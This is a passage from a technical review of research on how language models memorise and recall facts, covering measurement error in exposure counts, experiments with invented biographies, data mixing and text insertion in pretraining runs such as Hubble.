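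Accuracy levelled off between 53% and 63% in the four models they examined most closely, and they interpret this as a limit on what pretraining alone can retain. Some of the limit probably comes from their wordings, such as "first saw the light in" for a birthplace. They acknowledge in an appendix that unusual wordings kept even large models from high scores.

### How counting noise distorts the comparison

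Errors in the counts make a recall curve flatter than it should be. Facts with very high counts include many that the search overcounted, so their true exposure is lower than it appears and the model recalls fewer of them than the count suggests. Facts with very low counts include many that the search undercounted. Statisticians call this flattening regression dilution. For random errors and a straight-line relation, *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in epidemiology, gives

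observed slope = true slope × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of true exposure and E the variance of the errors, both on the log scale here. In logistic regression the formula is only approximate, and it works best when the errors or the effect are small, according to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*.

Suppose the true base-10 log counts have a standard deviation of 1 (V = 1), and the measured counts are typically wrong by a factor of three (E = 0.23). The observed slope is then 81% of the true slope. A true slope of 1.4 appears as 1.1, so a tenfold increase in exposure seems to multiply the odds of recall by 3 instead of 4.

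If the counts are accurate for one model and noisy for another, two identical models will appear to differ. Suppose both have A's curve and the second model's facts appear in 100 documents on average. Its measured recall is 24% at 10 documents and 76% at 1,000, compared with 20% and 80% for the first model. The second model seems better at learning rare facts and worse at learning common ones, but only because its counts are noisy.

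Noise also distorts the comparison when it affects both models equally. Suppose A's facts average 200 documents and B's average 50, with the same errors as before. Among facts with a measured count of 100, the true count averages about 114 for A and 88 for B, because measured counts below a model's average tend to be too low and those above it too high. Near the midpoint, this gives A an advantage of about 4 points, which would hide most of B's 5-point lead. Adjusting with noisy counts therefore removes only part of the difference in exposure, and the remainder favours the model with the higher average.

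A researcher can correct for this by estimating E, for example from a hand-checked sample. Before fitting the curve, the researcher uses regression calibration to replace each count with the expected true count, given the measured count and the model's average. This corrects only random errors, so a constant undercount still shifts the midpoint.

### When exposure ranges do not overlap

If all of A's facts appear in more than 1,000 documents and all of B's in fewer than 500, no band contains facts from both models. Software will still produce an adjusted comparison by extending each curve into a range where that model has no data, so the result depends on the formula chosen for the curve. For example, the Llama curve, with 97% of its data from rarer facts, was at least 14 points too low for common facts with up to 10,000 sentences. That error is larger than most of the gaps such comparisons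 are meant to detect.

The safe course is to list how many facts each model has in each band, compare the models only where both have enough, say 50, and report what share of the questions remains. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, warns that restricting a sample this way changes what the study estimates. If A and B overlap only among common facts, the comparison does not measure recall of rare ones. A researcher who can search both corpora can do better by choosing the questions by count, adding facts that are rare for A and common for B until the ranges overlap.

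### Comparing models with secret corpora

For models with secret training data, *Predictable Confabulations* related recall to model size and a rough measure of topic frequency. Its main analysis covered 16 Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model listed ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from energy to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated checker scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The paper estimated a topic's frequency by the number of works on it in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly publications. These counts ranged from 32 to 8.6 million.

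The fitted curve is

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function used above for recall curves. Model size alone explained 42% of the variance, and topic frequency added 18 points, for a total of 60%. The coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in size improves recall as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works on a topic.

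That comparison probably understates the effect of exposure. The researchers knew each model's size but had only a rough proxy for exposure, so regression dilution flattens the frequency slope much more than the size slope. As the paper acknowledges, a topic with more works also has more facts to learn, not just more repetition of each one. The models also chose which references to list. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter one, so the larger model got its higher score on less-cited works.

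The paper reports that the variance explained rises to 74–94% within individual families, but these figures are not comparable with the 60%. The 60% covers 384 combinations of model and topic, while each within-family figure comes from a line fitted to three to six models. A line fitted to three random points explains half the variance on average. The most comparable figure for all 16 models is 79%, which comes from a line relating each model's quality to its size and is within the same range.

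The paper calculates its error margins as if the 384 combinations were independent, and notes that accounting for clustering would widen them. For the effect of model size, the effective sample is closer to 16 models in four families.

Models of equal size scored very differently. With 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 scored 0.32 and Qwen3 scored 0.05. With 70 billion, Llama 3.1 scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.45. Such differences also matter for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed size of closed models from their accuracy on obscure facts. Without counts from the Llama and Qwen3 training corpora, nobody outside the developers can tell how much of Qwen3's low score comes from low exposure to scholarly references.

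## Training small models on invented facts

Researchers who invent the facts can count a model's exposures to each one exactly instead of estimating them. If they make up a woman called Anya Briar Forger and write every sentence about her, no other text states her birthday. Most experiments of this kind follow the design of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which generated biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained small models on them from scratch.

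### Building the biographies

Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work in six sentences. One describes Anya, who was born in 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. The design, with later refinements, suggests six rules for inventing facts.

1. Draw each answer at random from a list of known length, independently of the others. A model then can't work out Anya's employer from her university, and the researcher can calculate how often a guess succeeds. Allen-Zhu and Li broke this rule once, by making the city of work the site of the employer's headquarters. Models tended to link that city to the employer instead of the person, and it was the attribute they recalled worst. Many of the employers also had headquarters in New York, which made the city easy to guess.

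2. Combine names at random, so that they carry no clue to the answers. If the model has also trained on real text, search that text for the names first.

3. Write many sentence templates for each attribute, and shuffle the order of the sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li used about 50 templates per attribute.

4. Keep some templates for testing. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, wrote 25 per attribute and, for each person, trained on 20 and tested on the other five. The model therefore never trained on the test sentence, though it had trained on the same template with other people's names.

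5. Keep some people out of question practice. A model trained only on biographies has to learn how to answer questions, but practising on Anya's questions would also teach it her answers. Allen-Zhu and Li practised on half the people and tested on the other half.

6. Assign exposure at random, and include people with none to set the guessing floor.

### Reading recall from the answer's tokens

Teaching every checkpoint to answer questions would take too much compute, so Zucchet and colleagues measured recall on the biographies themselves. Their templates always put the person's name and the type of attribute before the attribute's value. In "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", the model has all the information it needs before "Shanghai", so the probability it gives to "Shanghai" measures recall directly.

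One of their two scores, attribute accuracy, counts an answer as correct only if the model predicts all of its tokens. Requiring every token matters because the first can be easy to guess. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, always predicting the most common first token is right for 37% of universities, presumably because so many names begin with "University".

Attribute loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the answer's tokens, excluding the rest of the sentence. Without learning anything about individuals, a model can still learn that there are 800 possible birthplaces, all equally likely. Its loss on a birthplace would then be log₂ 800, or about 9.6 bits. Zucchet and colleagues call this level the no-knowledge baseline, and a model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

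### Memorised but not answerable

Allen-Zhu and Li first gave each person one biography, with fixed wording and order, and repeated it hundreds of times. The model learned to predict the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But after training on questions about half the people, it correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better.

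The score rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and varying only the order gave 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only one wording of each biography, the classifier identified the employer's name about 2% of the time or less until just before the employer appeared. The model had learned which employer follows a particular date, city, university and subject, so a question that gave only the person's name lacked the information it relied on. When the model had seen five varied biographies per person, the classifier identified nearly every attribute soon after the person's name.

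The number of exposures can therefore be misleading if they all share one wording. Five hundred copies of a press release may teach a model less than five independent articles. But the near-total failure is probably specific to a corpus without any variety. When Allen-Zhu and Li wrote varied biographies for only some people, recall also improved for people with a single biography. Mixing the practice questions into pretraining raised the single-wording score to 86.6%.

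A model trained on varied wordings of a fact may still be unable to use it in other ways. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for some animal, and stated each fact in ten ways. After fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered every direct question correctly. It got only 52.5% of the reversed questions right, and 38.8% of those that required both facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. It assigned the capital's name about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as it did without the "not".

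Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on passages that identify the capital only indirectly, for example by giving each of several cities a colour and stating the capital's colour. This raised the two scores to 97.5% and 92.5%. The experiment covers only 40 facts, but the gaps are large, so a perfect score on direct questions doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the fact well.

### How many biographies fit in a model

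Because the answers come from lists of known length, the information in a biography can be calculated. Choosing one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. The table uses the lists from a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024).

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 200 years × 12 months × 28 days = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
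| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The city of work adds no information because the employer determines it. The model must also learn which of 160 million possible names exist, which takes about log₂(160,000,000 / N) bits per person for N people.

The model's loss shows how much of this information it has stored. For the attributes, and leaving out the names,

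bits stored per person = 47.6 − loss on the answers, in bits.

A model that guesses at random has stored nothing and has a loss of 47.6 bits per person, while a model that has stored everything has a loss of zero. To calculate how many bits a model stores per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li added the bits for names to the bits stored about each person, multiplied by the number of people and divided by the number of parameters. Their models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters.

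After 1,000 exposures to each biography, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly all the data if storing it took no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

A model with 10 million parameters could therefore hold about 20 million bits, enough for biographies of about 355,000 people. With that many people, each biography takes 56.4 bits, including about 8.8 for the name. At 100 exposures, the limit falls to about 174,000 people.

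Differences between model designs also depended on exposure. At 1,000 exposures, the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs stored about the same amount, so a comparison limited to very common facts would have found little difference. At 100, Llama and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this gap to one type of layer that takes longer to train.

Their best-known extrapolation is that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. The capacity figure is based on experiments, but the comparison depends on their belief that some 20 billion words of such text contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which uses capacity to guess the size of closed models, cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

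### Three stages of learning

Zucchet and colleagues followed recall throughout training, mostly in a model with 44 million parameters. The model learned in three stages. It quickly learned which answers are possible for each attribute, reaching the no-knowledge baseline. Its loss then stayed there for a long time. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, so the model seems to need a roughly fixed number of biographies per person before it starts to learn about any of them.

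Zucchet and colleagues think that during the plateau the model is learning which earlier tokens to use. When a transformer predicts a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token, and to recall a birthplace it must draw on the name. Until it does, its errors don't correct the parameters that should store the link between name and birthplace. To test this, they trained a new model from scratch but supplied the attention weights of a copy that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

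When some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned facts about the rarer people more slowly. Very uneven exposure lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model memorised a few people's biographies.

With 128,000 people, training on a subset first and then on everyone gave 94.9% accuracy. Training on only 83,000 of them for the whole run gave 97.7% accuracy on that group, but only 63.3% across all 128,000.

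The recall curve is hard to interpret because two models with equal exposure to a fact may still differ in recall. One corpus may repeat other facts more, or the exposures may have come at different times. Zucchet and colleagues argue that a model doesn't retain data it saw before the plateau ended.

### Adding new people

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who appeared in none of its training text. Its loss on them was worse than the no-knowledge baseline, because it gave confident wrong answers where it should have spread its guesses evenly. These hallucinations began at about the same time as it started to learn real individuals. The model was less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on, so researchers might be able to detect some of the hallucinations.

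Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its recall of the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data restored some of the lost recall but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention weights hardly changed, so the researchers think the new associations overwrite old ones in the layers that store them.

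Further training on people who had rarely appeared in the model's earlier training data caused no such collapse. Accuracy on 120,000 of them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. An experiment that adds new facts to a trained model can therefore damage the knowledge it is meant to measure, so it needs to test old facts as well as new ones.

### When invented facts are guessable

Template biographies don't look much like web text. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built a more realistic dataset by having GPT-4o write about fictional events. GPT-4o produced 100 short premises, expanded each into a sheet of invented people, places and dates, and turned each sheet into 15 documents: news stories, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It then wrote five questions per document.

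To remove guessable questions, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each one without the document and dropped those it got right. After they removed duplicates, 3,036 of the 7,500 questions remained. They turned these into four-option multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on text that was 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web pages.

In one experiment, the training documents covered only two thirds of the events, and the rest served as a control. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

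| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on events that were in the model's training data and by 12.9 points on events that were not. The half-point difference is well within the margin of error of about three points. Training on web pages alone brought no improvement, so the gain came from the fiction. Almost none of this gain, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues call "leaky", can be attributed to learning particular facts.

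Part of the leak came from the answer options. A program took the incorrect options from the answers to other questions, and many didn't fit. One question asks who discovered a phenomenon called the Waterfall Whisper, and the options are "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and a phrase about acoustic engineering. "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in about a third of all questions. In 30% of the questions about left-out events that the model newly got right, it had just stopped choosing "Western and Eastern". Kirchenbauer and colleagues have since generated a new set of options to avoid these problems.

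The rest of the leak may occur because GPT-4o wrote all the documents and questions, so a model that trains on some of this fiction may learn what GPT-4o's invented names and answers tend to look like. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that shared words and names didn't explain the gains on particular questions.

Their filter couldn't have caught either problem, because GPT-4o took the blind test in free-answer form and without training on the other fiction. A stricter blind test uses the final question format on a model trained on the same kind of text about other events. Drawing the answers at random, as in the biographies, also helps, because a language model asked for plausible details tends to choose ones that another model is likely to guess.

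### Mixing biographies into web text

Real facts appear in a corpus alongside much other text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web pages and trained models of various sizes on the mixture. Recall rose abruptly as the share of biographies increased. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the tokens or less, but about 80% of the facts at 40%.

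Longer training didn't help below the threshold. With a 20% share, recall stayed near zero in two models even after each biography had appeared at least 200 times. Lack of capacity can't explain this for the smaller model. It had 70 million parameters, which by Allen-Zhu and Li's ratio could hold about 140 million bits, while its 320,000 biographies would need about 18 million if they resemble the ones calculated above.

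Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain the threshold by how a model divides its capacity. Training lowers the total loss over all the text, so capacity goes wherever it reduces that loss most. For a small model, learning another general pattern of web text reduces the loss more than storing a rarely stated fact. Larger models have already learned more of those patterns, so rare facts become worth storing. In a test with uneven exposure, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

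The researchers confirmed a surprising consequence of this explanation by deleting half of the 1.28 million people from the training data. They kept biographies at 20% of the tokens, so each remaining person appeared twice as often. Recall rose from near zero to 37%, measured over all 1.28 million people, including those deleted.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect when they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. The junk cut the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20 after 100 exposures, 3 after 300, and 1.3 after 1,000. Putting a special marker before each useful biography lowered the factor at 100 exposures from 20 to 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that website names could serve as such markers in real training data.

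Studies therefore have to report exposure both as a count and as a share of the training text, because stating a fact 200 times in a small corpus of biographies isn't equivalent to stating it 200 times among billions of unrelated words.

### Producing a fact and recognising it

A model may be able to confirm an answer that it can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced both abilities by fine-tuning eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, each stated in ten ways. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari. They tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by asking whether a named substance was the cure, using both the right answer and a wrong one.

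In all eight models, verification improved before generation. The gap between the two usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout training in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily while the gap opened and closed, so the gap could not be detected from the loss.

Some of this gap would appear even if a model stored facts in only one way, because recognising an answer takes less information than producing it. Suppose a model has narrowed Anya's birth city from 200 options to 20. If it has to name the city and picks one of the 20 at random, it's right 5% of the time. If it has to judge whether a given city is correct and accepts any of the 20, it always accepts the right one and rejects about 90% of wrong ones, for an average accuracy of 95%. That accuracy also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are.

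Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on unrelated facts. Generation scores collapsed, while verification scores fell more slowly and levelled off higher. For some facts, the researchers also replaced the answer in every training sentence. The models then produced the new answer but, when asked, confirmed both the old and the new one. No training sentence had stated that the old answer was wrong.

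Yes-or-no questions therefore give a higher estimate of what a model has learned than open questions, and after an update they can count two incompatible answers as learned. Because generation and verification need different amounts of exposure, recall curves from the two formats shouldn't be compared.

### From small models to large ones

Results about the direction of an effect seem likely to hold for large models trained on natural text. Varied wording helped in template biographies, and in *FictionalQA* training on varied documents helped models more than training on the fact sheets behind them. The *FictionalQA* comparison is weaker evidence, because there were few fact sheets and the models saw them more often during training. Gu, Lyu and colleagues found the threshold in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also found that larger models within the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma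 2 families generally reach 60% accuracy on PopQA for subjects with fewer Wikipedia page views. Page views measure fame, so this only indirectly supports a threshold in exposure.

The numbers are much less likely to transfer. Even among experiments on very similar biographies, the amount of exposure a fact needs varies widely. In Zucchet and colleagues' run with 128,000 people, the model reached 94.9% after an average of about 16 biographies per person (16,000 steps of 128 biographies each). At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about those people filled only about a tenth of the model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li filled their models to the limit and needed 1,000 exposures to reach 2 bits per parameter. In Gu, Lyu and colleagues' mixtures, 200 or more exposures could produce almost no learning. The exposure needed depends on how full the model is, what else it trains on and how large it is.

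Two bits per parameter is therefore closer to a ceiling under good conditions than an estimate of what a released model stores. The figure applies to random facts, which a model can't compress. Real facts are partly predictable from one another, so a model may answer more questions than it could if it had to store each fact separately. A released model must also use some of its capacity for grammar, code and everything else in its corpus.

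Invented facts also make up a much larger share of these mixtures than any single source does of a real corpus. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mostly used shares of 10% or more, whereas Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether their fiction would have any visible effect at a share of 0.0005%. Testing this requires inserting text into a much larger pretraining run, as *Hubble* does.

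## Adding and removing facts in a realistic training run

In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues added chosen texts to otherwise ordinary pretraining data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web pages. For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model and a perturbed model, which got the same pages plus the added texts. The added texts, including repeated copies, total 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. That is much closer to real conditions than a mixture with 10% invented biographies. However, Meta trained Llama 3 on at least 15 trillion tokens, which is at least 30 times the size of Hubble's larger corpus.

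### Assigning copies at random

The added texts include invented biographies, benchmark questions with their answers, and passages from books. In one biography, an example from Wei and colleagues' slides, Philip Kivikko is from Finland and was born in Kitee. One PopQA question is about who wrote *Holiday*, and the inserted text includes the answer, Philip Barry.

1. They searched the web pages for existing copies. For texts longer than ten tokens, they removed every page that shared long stretches of wording with an added text. This cost 7,540 pages, less than 0.002% of the corpus. Benchmark questions are often so short that many pages match them, so there they kept the pages and dropped the question.
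2. They assigned each text at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. For every text with 256 copies, about ten got a single copy and 28 got none. Heavily repeated texts give such consistent results that a small sample is enough.
3. They inserted each copy as a separate document between two web pages. They never split a copy across two training sequences.
4. They tested the standard and perturbed models on all the texts, including those with no copies.

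The first step removes text with matching wording, but not text that states the same facts in other words. Kivikko is invented, so the researchers chose exactly how often the model saw his birthplace. Pages about *Holiday* and its author stayed in the corpus, so each inserted copy of the PopQA question adds to an unknown number of ordinary statements of the same fact. Recall on the questions with no inserted copies shows the effect of those statements alone.

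Randomisation also allowed Wei and colleagues to run a small test of whether models memorise passages from popular books better than passages from obscure ones. They expected so, because the web discusses popular books more. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter model only a slight one. The test measured memorisation of exact wording, so popularity may still affect how well models recall facts.

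### Recall by number of copies

For the biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered personal details with nearly 100% accuracy after only 16 copies when the prompt included the biography up to the detail being tested. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt included only the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same weakness in small models trained on a single wording of each biography. Accuracy also varied by type of detail. The 8-billion-parameter model could complete ID codes from the preceding text but not from the name, whereas it could reconstruct email addresses from either.

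Wei and colleagues drew names to fit each person's nationality, so even the standard models, which had never trained on the biographies, correctly guessed a fair number of nationalities from the name alone.

A later study, *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough recall curve for the PopQA questions. Its mock tests had 500 questions, 30% of which the perturbed model had trained on. It used the standard model's answers for the other 70%, so any error in the total score came from the inserted questions. The error was 2.4 points with one copy of each inserted question, 11.6 points with 16 copies and 24.0 points with 64 or 256. Dividing by 0.3 gives average gains of about 8, 39 and 80 points on the inserted questions. The figure for one copy is probably slightly too high, because the published errors include some sampling noise.

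The table lists these gains alongside the chance that a model has a lower loss on an inserted biography than on a withheld one (0.5 means no difference). All the models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Biographies, 1 billion parameters | Biographies, 8 billion parameters | PopQA gain, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | about 8 points |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | not reported |
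| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | about 39 points |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | about 80 points, pooled with 256 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 80 points, pooled with 64 |

The smaller model needed about 64 copies to separate the biographies as well as the larger one did with 16. Because both models trained on the same randomly assigned copies, differences in exposure can't explain this gap.

The PopQA column overstates how well a model learns a fact from ordinary prose, since each copy has the exact wording of the test. The gain also depends on what the model could already recall. At 64 or 256 copies, the gain was about 64 points on the questions easiest for the standard model and about 93 on medium-difficulty questions, presumably because the standard model already answered many of the easy ones correctly. Researchers who insert real facts should therefore report the starting level too, since models with equal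 gains can differ in recall.

### Changing the wording

Wei and colleagues also trained models on 100 billion tokens in which every copy of a biography was a different paraphrase by GPT-4.1 mini. A program checked that each paraphrase still contained all the details. When the prompt gave the whole biography except one detail and the model chose that detail from several candidates, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases scored 89%, compared with 100% for the one trained on identical copies. When the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high copy numbers. The 1-billion-parameter version could not produce any of the details in free-form answers.

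The models learned much less from paraphrased benchmark questions than from exact copies. After training on paraphrases of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, models of both sizes answered the original questions no better than chance. A recall curve measured with exact copies therefore shouldn't be used in place of one measured with varied prose.

### The same count in a longer run

In almost every test, the 8-billion-parameter model's memory of the inserted texts rose more slowly as the number of copies increased when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution.

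Forgetting is one likely cause. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had measured it after each exposure to a fact. They resumed pretraining OLMo on its original data from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages written by GPT-4 about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different paraphrases, or only once. The researchers tracked the log probability the model gave to the answers in related test sentences.

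The log probability jumped after each exposure, then fell again. To describe the fall, they calculated

retained share = (current value − value before the first exposure) / (peak after the last exposure − value before the first exposure).

This share declined as a power of the number of training steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but their effect faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two had reached a similar level. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. Later checkpoints did not gain more than earlier ones, which suggests that a model doesn't get better at learning individual facts as pretraining proceeds.

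A simple calculation connects forgetting to dilution. If each exposure adds a similar gain and the gains fade independently, then

final gain ≈ number of exposures × gain per exposure × average share that survives to the end of training.

In a longer run, more training follows the typical exposure to a fact, so a smaller share of the recall gained from it survives. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each gain vanishes after 10 billion more tokens. Of 256 evenly spread copies, about 26 would still count at the end of a 100-billion-token run, but only about five at the end of a 500-billion-token run. Recall would then depend on the fact's share of the text, whereas it would depend on the raw count if gains never faded. Real forgetting lies somewhere between these extremes, and Chang and colleagues found that the first exposure adds more than later ones. A researcher comparing models trained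 on corpora of different sizes should therefore compare them once at equal counts and once at equal shares, and trust the conclusion only if both comparisons agree.

Hubble's design doesn't rule out causes besides forgetting. The longer run also produces a better model of web text in general, and competition for capacity, which Gu, Lyu and colleagues proposed for their mixtures, could have the same effect as forgetting.

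### When the exposures come

Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The finished model showed no memory of the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter. A model given the copies only in the last quarter showed more memory of them than the model whose copies were spread over the whole run.

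Banaei and colleagues found a different pattern in the last stage of OLMo 2's pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens. Documents inserted early left almost the same trace in the final model as documents inserted late. Intermediate checkpoints showed that two effects had cancelled. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, falls steadily to zero in this stage, so early documents caused a larger initial gain (0.084 against 0.022, in units that the next part explains). But the model retained at most 21% of that gain, compared with up to 82% for the latest documents, which leaves about 0.018 in both cases.

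The effect of timing thus depends on the learning-rate schedule. In Hubble, the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, which may be why late copies kept their advantage. A researcher who inserts facts in only part of a run should report the schedule and test several checkpoints, because testing only the final model can miss how much it forgot.

### Why each inserted text needs a partner

Banaei and colleagues worked with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published both the model and the order of its training data. They grouped candidate documents by source and length, sorted them by how poorly the starting checkpoint predicted them, and paired neighbouring documents. A coin flip decided which document from each of the 7,814 pairs went into the training data. They then re-ran the stage with the official data in its original order, apart from the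 replaced passages, and used the institute's released model as the control.

The gain for each document is the average log probability per token in the new model minus that in the control model, measured in nats (natural log units). A gain of 0.0232 nats per token means that tokens became about 2.3% more probable on average.

ArXiv papers that the model had trained on once gained 0.0232 nats per token more than their partners. But the partners, which neither model had trained on in this stage, gained 0.0421. The inserted papers therefore gained about 0.065 nats per token, and a researcher who compared the two models only on those papers would have estimated the effect of inserting them at nearly three times its real size. ArXiv papers made up 61 million of the 67 million inserted tokens, so the new model had probably become better at predicting such papers in general. The partners of Wikipedia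 pages gained only 0.0107.

These figures measure the probability of whole documents. A test of facts faces the same problem, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues found with their fictional events. In Hubble, the perturbed models gave higher probabilities to the biographies with no copies than the standard models did, and they also did slightly better on withheld PopQA questions. The two control groups split the result:

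total improvement = (inserted − withheld, in the perturbed model) + (perturbed − standard model, on the withheld facts).

The first part is the effect of the inserted facts themselves, and the second is what the model learned from similar texts. The formula assumes that inserted and withheld facts are equally hard, which random assignment ensures on average.

A good partner resembles the inserted fact in kind but shares no content with it. In Hubble, this condition failed for ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, because many of its items begin with the same sentence and differ only in the question that follows. Hubble randomly inserted some of these items into the training data and withheld others. The perturbed models then answered more than half of the withheld items correctly, while the standard models got almost none, because the withheld items were near-copies of inserted ones.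 Wei and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use ELLie to study dilution. The same could happen with facts if an inserted question asks for Dante's birthplace and a withheld one asks which famous poet was born in Florence.

The inserted and withheld texts should also be in the same format. In one part of their study, Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as text derived from LaTeX, a typesetting language, and left their withheld partners as text from PDF files. The control model alone could tell the two groups apart with a score of 0.84 (0.5 is chance), although it had trained on neither. The difference disappeared when they scored both groups in the same format. The gain on the PDF version of an inserted paper was only about 35% of the gain on the LaTeX version, with a margin from 10% to 53%, so a change of format can hide much of what a model has learned.

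### Several experiments in one run

Training a model to test a single question is expensive. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The experiments changed 1.8% of the training text in total. The model scored 55.15% on withheld benchmark questions, compared with 55.51% for a baseline trained without the experiments, so the changes did little damage to general performance.

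Experiments in a shared run can interfere with each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this in advance. For each experiment, they briefly trained an intermediate checkpoint with that experiment's data as about 1% of the text, then measured the outcome of every experiment. They found no significant interference, though they considered the test unsuitable for one of the ten experiments. To check that the method can detect interference, they applied it to benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised the score on its harder companion, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. Two sets of invented facts about the same people or places could interfere in the same way. Wei and colleagues checked for interference more directly by training three small models, each with only one type of inserted text, and got the same results as in the combined run.

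One of the ten experiments adjusted exposure during training according to the model's recall. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model gave to the answers to questions about four fictional texts, then inserted more or fewer paraphrases to keep that probability near a rising target. The final probability was 0.05 against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The program inserted 26 million tokens in total, or about 6.5 million per text. A typical Hubble insertion has about 100 tokens, so 256 copies add up to about 25,000 tokens.

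The feedback design can show how much text a model needs to stay at a given level of recall. It can't produce a curve of recall against exposure, because the program sets exposure in response to recall. If the program controlled each fact separately, the hardest facts would get the most copies, and recall could appear to fall as exposure rises. To estimate the effect of exposure, researchers have to fix the number of copies before training starts.

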